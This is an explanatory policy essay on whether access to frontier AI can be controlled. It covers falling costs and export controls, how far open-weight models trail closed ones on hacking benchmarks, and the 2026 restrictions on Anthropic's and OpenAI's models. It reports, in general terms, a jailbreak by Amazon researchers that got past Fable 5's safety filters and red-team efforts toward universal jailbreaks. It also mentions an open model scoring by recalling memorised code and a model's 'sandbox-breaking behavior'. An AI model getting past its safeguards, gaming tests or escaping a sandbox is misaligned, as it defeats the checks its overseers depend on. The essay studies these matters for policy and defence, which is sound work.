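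She explains the difference by imagining that a small nuclear weapon required less and less uranium, and that the uranium needed less and less enrichment. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to suspect anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Inspections would become more intrusive and less effective. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, which is one reason nuclear controls are a poor guide to AI.

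Encryption followed roughly this course. According to *How powerful AIs get cheap*, the US Navy paid $50,000 (about $1 million in today's money) in 1943 for each of its Bombes, the machines that broke German ciphers. For three decades after the war, cryptography needed special hardware or mainframe computers, so governments could largely keep it to themselves. Researchers published strong methods in the late 1970s, personal computers became fast enough to run them by the early 1990s, and the US government had lost control of encryption by about 2000. Few people regret this, because encryption mainly protects its users. But the essay warns that a technology better suited to attack could spread the same way.

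Toner's distinction also explains why she thinks export controls on chips can limit frontier training but can't stop someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement.

The claim "access can be controlled only for the most capable models" therefore has two meanings. If "most capable" means the best models at any given time, control can remain feasible for as long as those models need enormous clusters, although which models are the best will keep changing. If it means all models at least as capable as a fixed standard, such as GPT-4, control may be feasible when the first such model appears and hopeless a few years later. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the claim because they interpret it differently.

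A rule that uses training compute as a proxy for capability has the same ambiguity. Scharre considers the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the 2023 US executive order. Officials would have to raise it as training runs grew if they wanted to keep covering only the frontier, but lower it to about 10^24 by 2028 if they wanted to keep covering the abilities that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2024. Lowering it makes sense only if those abilities turn out to be dangerous and society has not found another defence against them.

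Some people reply that rank is what matters even for misuse, because defenders with the best models can protect everyone against attackers with weaker ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. The argument is more convincing for computer security, where a better model may find and repair a flaw before a weaker one can exploit it, than for biology, where defenders may have to develop and distribute a vaccine.

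### When enforcement becomes too expensive

When the aim is to restrict access to a fixed level of capability, the practical question is how long enforcement can keep up. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, sets out a framework for this. People and organisations weigh what a capability is worth to them against the cost of acquiring it, so as the cost falls, more of them have a reason to try. The authorities will tolerate access for only some of them. Enforcement has to stop the rest, and their number grows as long as costs keep falling. If stopping them eventually takes more work than the authorities can sustain, the regime fails. Controls can therefore weaken without any change in policy or any mistake by the people who run them.

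As a hypothetical example, suppose that ten organisations would pay $100 million for a capability, that the authorities accept all ten having it, and that each tenfold fall in price multiplies the number of interested parties by five. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, the price falls tenfold every 19 months. There would be 50 interested parties after 19 months, 250 after a little over three years and 1,250 after almost five. A regime that could stop at most 200 unauthorised parties would reach that limit after about three years.

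If export controls made the capability ten times more expensive for everyone the authorities distrust, each stage would arrive 19 months later, and the number of interested parties would then grow as before. If costs fell 14-fold a year, the same controls would delay each stage by only ten months. Sytsma therefore regards export controls and rules on cloud access as ways to gain a limited amount of time. He adds that they mostly influence people for whom the capability is barely worth its price. A government willing to pay ten times as much will probably still buy it.

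Falling costs don't guarantee that control fails in this framework, because failure also requires other conditions, some of which policy can influence. To lengthen the window, Sytsma mainly advises investing in enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of people to monitor grows. In the invented example, hiring enough inspectors to stop twice as many parties would add only about eight months. Checks by a few chip makers and cloud companies on their own customers could remain effective much longer, since the authorities would supervise the same few companies however many customers there were. But this works only while people who want the capability still need those suppliers.

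Inspection gets harder as a capability takes less hardware to train. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At half their full speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, so the limit initially leaves a comfortable margin. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years the same capability needs a twenty-seventh as much compute, and the same 16 chips can train it in under two months. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of enforcement methods for international AI agreements, identifies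 detecting hidden computing capacity as the task most likely to fail when the threshold comes down. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The alternative is to slow the improvement in algorithms. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and Barnett argues that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI progress for more than a few months. He considers tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Monitoring is easier because few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and rules for human researchers would achieve much less if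 AI systems could do the research themselves. Such rules would also interfere with far more legitimate work than a requirement to report large training runs.

Sytsma would use the time gained by controls to add safeguards at the later steps between a capability and a disaster. Someone who gets expert advice from a cheap model on making a pathogen still needs DNA and laboratory equipment. Pilz and colleagues likewise suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, because those supplies may still be scarce enough to control once everyone has access to the model.

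## How far do downloadable models trail the best ones?

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It sets a rough limit on how long restrictions on closed models can keep a capability from people who would misuse it, because the restrictions stop working once someone publishes an equally capable model. A developer with 1% of the leader's budget might need three years to train a model as good as the leader's, but people who only want to use one rarely wait that long, because Moonshot, Z.ai and a few other companies spend heavily on training and then publish the weights.

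### General ability

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. In October 2025, the best open-weight models were on average three months and about 7 points behind the best closed ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) makes the same comparison for the first five months of 2026 and finds a lag of four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

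*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and calculated the lag on the day each open model's weights came out. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. After release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by 3 December.

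Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with 50% success. By Mozilla's estimate, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lead of 4.4 months therefore means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. When the best closed models manage 12-hour tasks, the best open ones manage about seven hours. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

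### Hacking ability

For a regulator worried about misuse, the lag on a specific dangerous ability matters more than the average lag. The most detailed public measurement, which AISI published in July 2026, covers hacking. AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

The first part of the test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, breaking cryptography and working out what a compiled program does. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 called for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well at all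 four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part was a simulated attack on a company's network, called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new.

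AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI may have slightly overestimated the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

The open models were much cheaper to run on both the short tasks and the network attack. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost 28 cents against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' list prices, and other hosts may charge more or less. Still, an attacker who waits a few months for an open model probably also pays much less per task.

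Epoch AI has since put the lag on hacking at the upper end of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, matched a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't show that open models had fallen further behind since July.

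### Models that run on one machine

The best open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are too large for a home computer. Mozilla lists a configuration with at least 64 AI chips for serving Kimi K3. Someone who wants to run a model at home, where no hosting company can see what it is doing, has to choose a much smaller one and accept a longer lag behind the best models.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that fit on a single top-of-the-range gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, trail the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which the South Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74% on a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. EXAONE has 32 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many. The 6 to 12 months include the time it takes for an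 open model of any size to catch up with the closed ones. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

Mozilla's more recent figures, from September 2026, give the gap in points on the Artificial Analysis index instead of months. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best model of any kind, and the best open model for a single GPU scored 23 points below it. These figures can't show whether the lag of 6 to 12 months has changed, but they show that a person with one GPU has to use a much less capable model than the best available.

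### Why the estimates differ

Even for a single model, the lag depends on the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) placed it on the Artificial Analysis index. The comparisons matched it with different closed models, or with the same closed model on different tests.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
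|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

Part of the difference probably comes from training on the tests. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it, and developers can also train models on similar questions. A 2026 comparison on 17 benchmarks suggests that the effect is large. For each benchmark, the lag was the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing it. It was four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions aren't published.

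The lag estimated from private tests may be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some developers of closed models have also had access to some of the "private" questions. But private tests can resemble public ones so closely that training on the public ones helps, in which case the lag on real work could be even longer.

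Developers' own results need similar caution. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with it, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) thought the model was somewhat brittle despite its exceptionally strong scores, though Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). But Barry's index put GLM-5.3 more than half a year behind.

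A model's memory of existing code can inflate such scores. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, as Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports. Closed models do this too, so the inflated scores don't necessarily make the lag look shorter than it is.

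Longer tasks may also reveal differences that don't show up on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven on the network attack, but AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on professional work, so Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and V4-Pro 41%. However, the 4.4-month lag that Mozilla reports also comes from long tasks, and it is no larger than the general average.

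An average can hide this variation. In his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suspects that the Artificial Analysis index doesn't represent the frontier very well. He expects open models to stay close behind mainly in coding, where public data is plentiful and a computer can check the answers. By contrast, in a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

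All these lags start when a closed model is released or announced, but laboratories have their best models before then. Raschka counts only models available to the public, which excludes Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 but offered only to selected organisations. The lag would be longer if it were measured from the day a laboratory first had an ability, but outsiders usually can't determine how much longer.

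### Months behind and size of the gap

Closed models can improve a great deal in four months, so a four-month lag can mean a large gap in capability. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro 337 and Ergo 323. Kimi was 93 days behind the frontier and Ergo a further 84 days behind Kimi, but the 31-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Kimi was more than twice the 14-point gap between Kimi and Ergo.

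Epoch AI's index has the same peculiarity. Epoch AI finds that the index's frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points should take about seven months to close, but the measured lag was four months. Closed models improve in jumps, and the lag is measured from the first closed model that matched or beat the open one, even if its score was much higher.

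The lag also measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, so a regulator cannot infer from it how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. AISI's comparison models predated a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI said it could not predict from its result whether open models would repeat that jump.

### Have open models matched the April 2026 jump?

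The jump came with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

Kimi K3 did not match this in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. That was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps, but only about as good as Opus 4.6 had been five months before. The best American models were by then averaging 28.5 steps. The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious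 result is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. With their safeguards switched off, the best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai introduced in August, came much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a free competitor, but Irregular also called GLM-5.3's performance the strongest it had seen from an open-weight model.

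For attacks with many stages, the evidence is more mixed. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated operations at least once. Irregular compared this to a progression it had seen in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Together with Barry's estimate, this suggests that by autumn open-weight models had matched the April jump in writing browser exploits, but perhaps not in hacking overall. Meanwhile, the best closed models had improved. Mythos Preview succeeded in about one in seven of its ExploitBench attempts, whereas the best American models in July succeeded on about half of the flaws, though different organisations ran the two tests.

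The best open-weight model for hacking may not be the best overall. Moonshot said in October that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model's 64-day lag in general ability is therefore a poor guide to how soon attackers will get a comparable hacking tool.

### How long control at the top can protect

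Judging by the hacking measurements, restrictions on the best closed models can keep an ability from people who rely on downloadable models until roughly four to seven months after the closed models appear. The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 is at the short end of that range, at least for writing exploits. People who can't rent or buy a server may have to wait a few months longer, and abilities that benchmarks measure poorly may take longer to spread. These figures don't cover biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to anything except hacking.

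Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already made restrictions on Mythos pointless. The tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest this was premature, because the best downloadable model was still much less capable than Mythos Preview, but the argument was much stronger by the end of September.

A government can't rely on the lag being the same few months with each new model, because it depends partly on what a handful of companies choose to publish. The lag could grow quickly if Z.ai and Moonshot stopped releasing weights, and it would disappear if a leading American laboratory published its best model.

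Keeping a new model secret for longer may not delay the open version, unless open developers train their models on its answers. Suppose a laboratory develops a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model will match it in July. If the laboratory waits until April to release its model, the public gets the ability three months later, but defenders must still be ready by July. They gain time only if the laboratory lets them use the model, or at least warns them about it, before April.

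## What happened when access to top models was restricted in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. In June, the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's next two models with almost no warning. By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two versions, one for everybody and one for customers it had vetted. Earlier US controls had mostly applied to chips, so these cases are the best evidence so far on whether anyone can control access to the most capable models once they exist.

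### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the 11 outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

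Anthropic justified the restriction by saying that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. An attacker with the same model could presumably have found them too.

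On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The group was still small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced tools.

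In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic had been working on these safeguards for months. It reported at the launch that outside researchers had spent over 1,000 hours trying to get past them without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic had kept models of this class from the public for 63 days.

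OpenAI restricted access less than Anthropic did. Its programme, Daybreak, began in May, and CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's, though still carefully gated. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 for general use and gave vetted security professionals versions that refused fewer requests. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were part of the same jump in hacking ability, so for part of the spring the public could use a model comparable to Mythos Preview, with safeguards, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview itself to about 50 organisations.

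OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels into which the company divided Daybreak in August. At the lower level, Daybreak Blue, approved defenders use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen requests about security. At the higher level, Daybreak Red, they can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced work such as chaining several exploits together. The ordinary version of Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Sol with Blue access 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Removing the filters changed very little on these requests because Sol's training still led it to refuse.

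Individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use and makes them attest that their work is authorised. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key. A few days before announcing the two levels, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

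In both programmes the developer chose whom to trust and could take its time. The government's intervention in June gave Anthropic no such choice.

### The directive of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for powerful new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they could choose together with the government. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorised compulsory licences for new models.

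Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, when the scheme was still weeks away. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its filters passed most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked the filters on hacking, and Anthropic offered it only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers the same day but kept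 its older models available.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many of the people covered by the directive were in the United States. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' software. A sales tool or a coding program may automatically send prompts to Fable for staff Anthropic has never dealt with. To obey the directive and still serve Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and in some cases of its customers' customers.

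### Why the government acted

In its letter, the Commerce Department cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

How serious this was depends on whether the method let people do anything they couldn't do with weaker models. Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's small, cheap models), could produce the same demonstration. If so, shutting down Fable 5 didn't keep anyone from getting a dangerous capability. Mayer Brown, relying on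 press reports, describes a more alarming concern that the bypass might give users the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks.

Anthropic explains the difference by saying that it sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone who gets slightly past them can get help only with those requests, not with the most harmful tasks. By the end of June, nobody had found what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also reports that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

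Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that if one narrow bypass justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything, since all known safeguards have some weakness. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a short pause. Officials may not be able to tell within a few days whether a narrow bypass will lead to a broad one, and a company can turn a hosted model back on, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack. Anthropic had disclosed at launch that the UK's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing.

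### Was it legal?

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. The department had never before used one to cut off every foreigner from a product that had needed no licence until then.

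The department relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the hacking ability of these models gave some factual basis for worrying about that risk, but knows of no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide rule.

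A more basic difficulty is that using a hosted model may not count as an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, inside the United States, the rules apply when someone releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person. A Fable user receives answers to questions but never sees the weights or the code. The Commerce Department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and had said in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to a technology was not a release. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

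The department's best reply may be that distillation makes giving a rival access to a model's answers a little like giving it the model. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, but the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country expressly exclude finished programs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. But the letter covered the models as a whole and listed no such items.

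Other laws might not have worked better. The Biden administration had created an export control category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The main sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it bars restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control specifying which technical features of a model cause concern, so that every developer would know the limit.

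The executive order of 2 June did not formally forbid this. Section 3(c) only rules out using the order's section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing, and the Commerce Department claimed its power from elsewhere. Still, the government imposed a licence on one company ten days after announcing a voluntary scheme. Rozenshtein called the result a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February.

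On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### How access came back

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the main obstacle was identifying users. Anthropic knew who the Mythos partners were and could give the government a list, but it could not do that for Fable 5, which it had offered to the general public.

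On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It limited the launch at the White House's request, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked a company to restrict a model ahead of its release. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default. The request depended on OpenAI's consent, but it avoided most of the problems with the June directive because no customer lost a product they were already using and nobody had to sort millions of people by nationality.

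The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often than before. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

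The shutdown is good evidence that a government can cut off a hosted frontier model. A single letter to the company ended access worldwide within hours, even though the company disagreed with the decision. A government could not have cut off GLM-5.2 this way once Z.ai published its weights the next day. But the Commerce Department was dealing with an American developer that complied, and it would have had no such power over a foreign one.

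The directive was much less successful at separating the people it was meant to stop from everyone else. It cut off Americans, allies and the security teams that Glasswing was supposed to help. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors. Even known Glasswing partners waited two weeks for an exemption. The government got a better filter and several promises, but no public evidence shows that the 18-day restriction prevented an attack.

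### One model in two versions

Anthropic has since kept the arrangement it introduced with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using it for version 5.1 in September and for version 5.2, released on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2. If its filters detect a high-risk request about hacking, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus 5 does the same for most biology research. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, for organisations and people that Anthropic has vetted.

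Anthropic vets security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded in October and which absorbed the members of Project Glasswing. Life scientists have a separate programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms for security work.

| Level of access | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | About two days |
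| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | About two weeks, longer when demand is high |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | No target |

An individual must show a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team access must prove its standing, for example with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw, and must attest that it checks its employees' backgrounds. The US government helps review every application for Specialized access. No access level permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data. By default, Anthropic keeps records of all use for 30 days to look for abuse.

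These checks can establish who someone is and whether they do security work for a living, information Anthropic lacked in June. They don't reveal what a person intends, and a criminal might take over an approved user's account. To make such takeovers harder, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods and stop accepting long-lived access keys from 15 December, even at the lowest level.

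Anthropic also lets people benefit from Mythos without being able to prompt it directly. On 21 August, it began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model for an attack. The scanner now runs on Mythos 5.2, and customers don't need to join the verification programme to use it. This reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it, because a patch reveals something about the flaw it repairs.

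Under this arrangement, Anthropic restricts particular uses of several models and no longer has to keep its most capable model from the public. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The two performed about equally on Anthropic's other security tests, according to Mediasat. Opus 5.5 is cheaper, and Anthropic recommends it for everyday work, but its less restricted version is also available only to verified users. A developer can apply this kind of control to models well below the frontier, provided it hosts them and keeps the weights private.

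The burden on ordinary users seems to be falling. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Security blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by 40%. Anthropic says that the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is true, better filters can reduce the burden of access control on users without weakening it, but the drop could also mean that the filters miss more harmful requests.

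### What defenders gained

Mythos Preview was restricted to give defenders time. By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, reviewers had raised 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and written 661 patches, of which the projects' maintainers had accepted 458. That is about one accepted patch for every four issues, though some of the issues may not be real flaws. OpenAI has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access, mainly for defenders with little money, such as water utilities and community banks.

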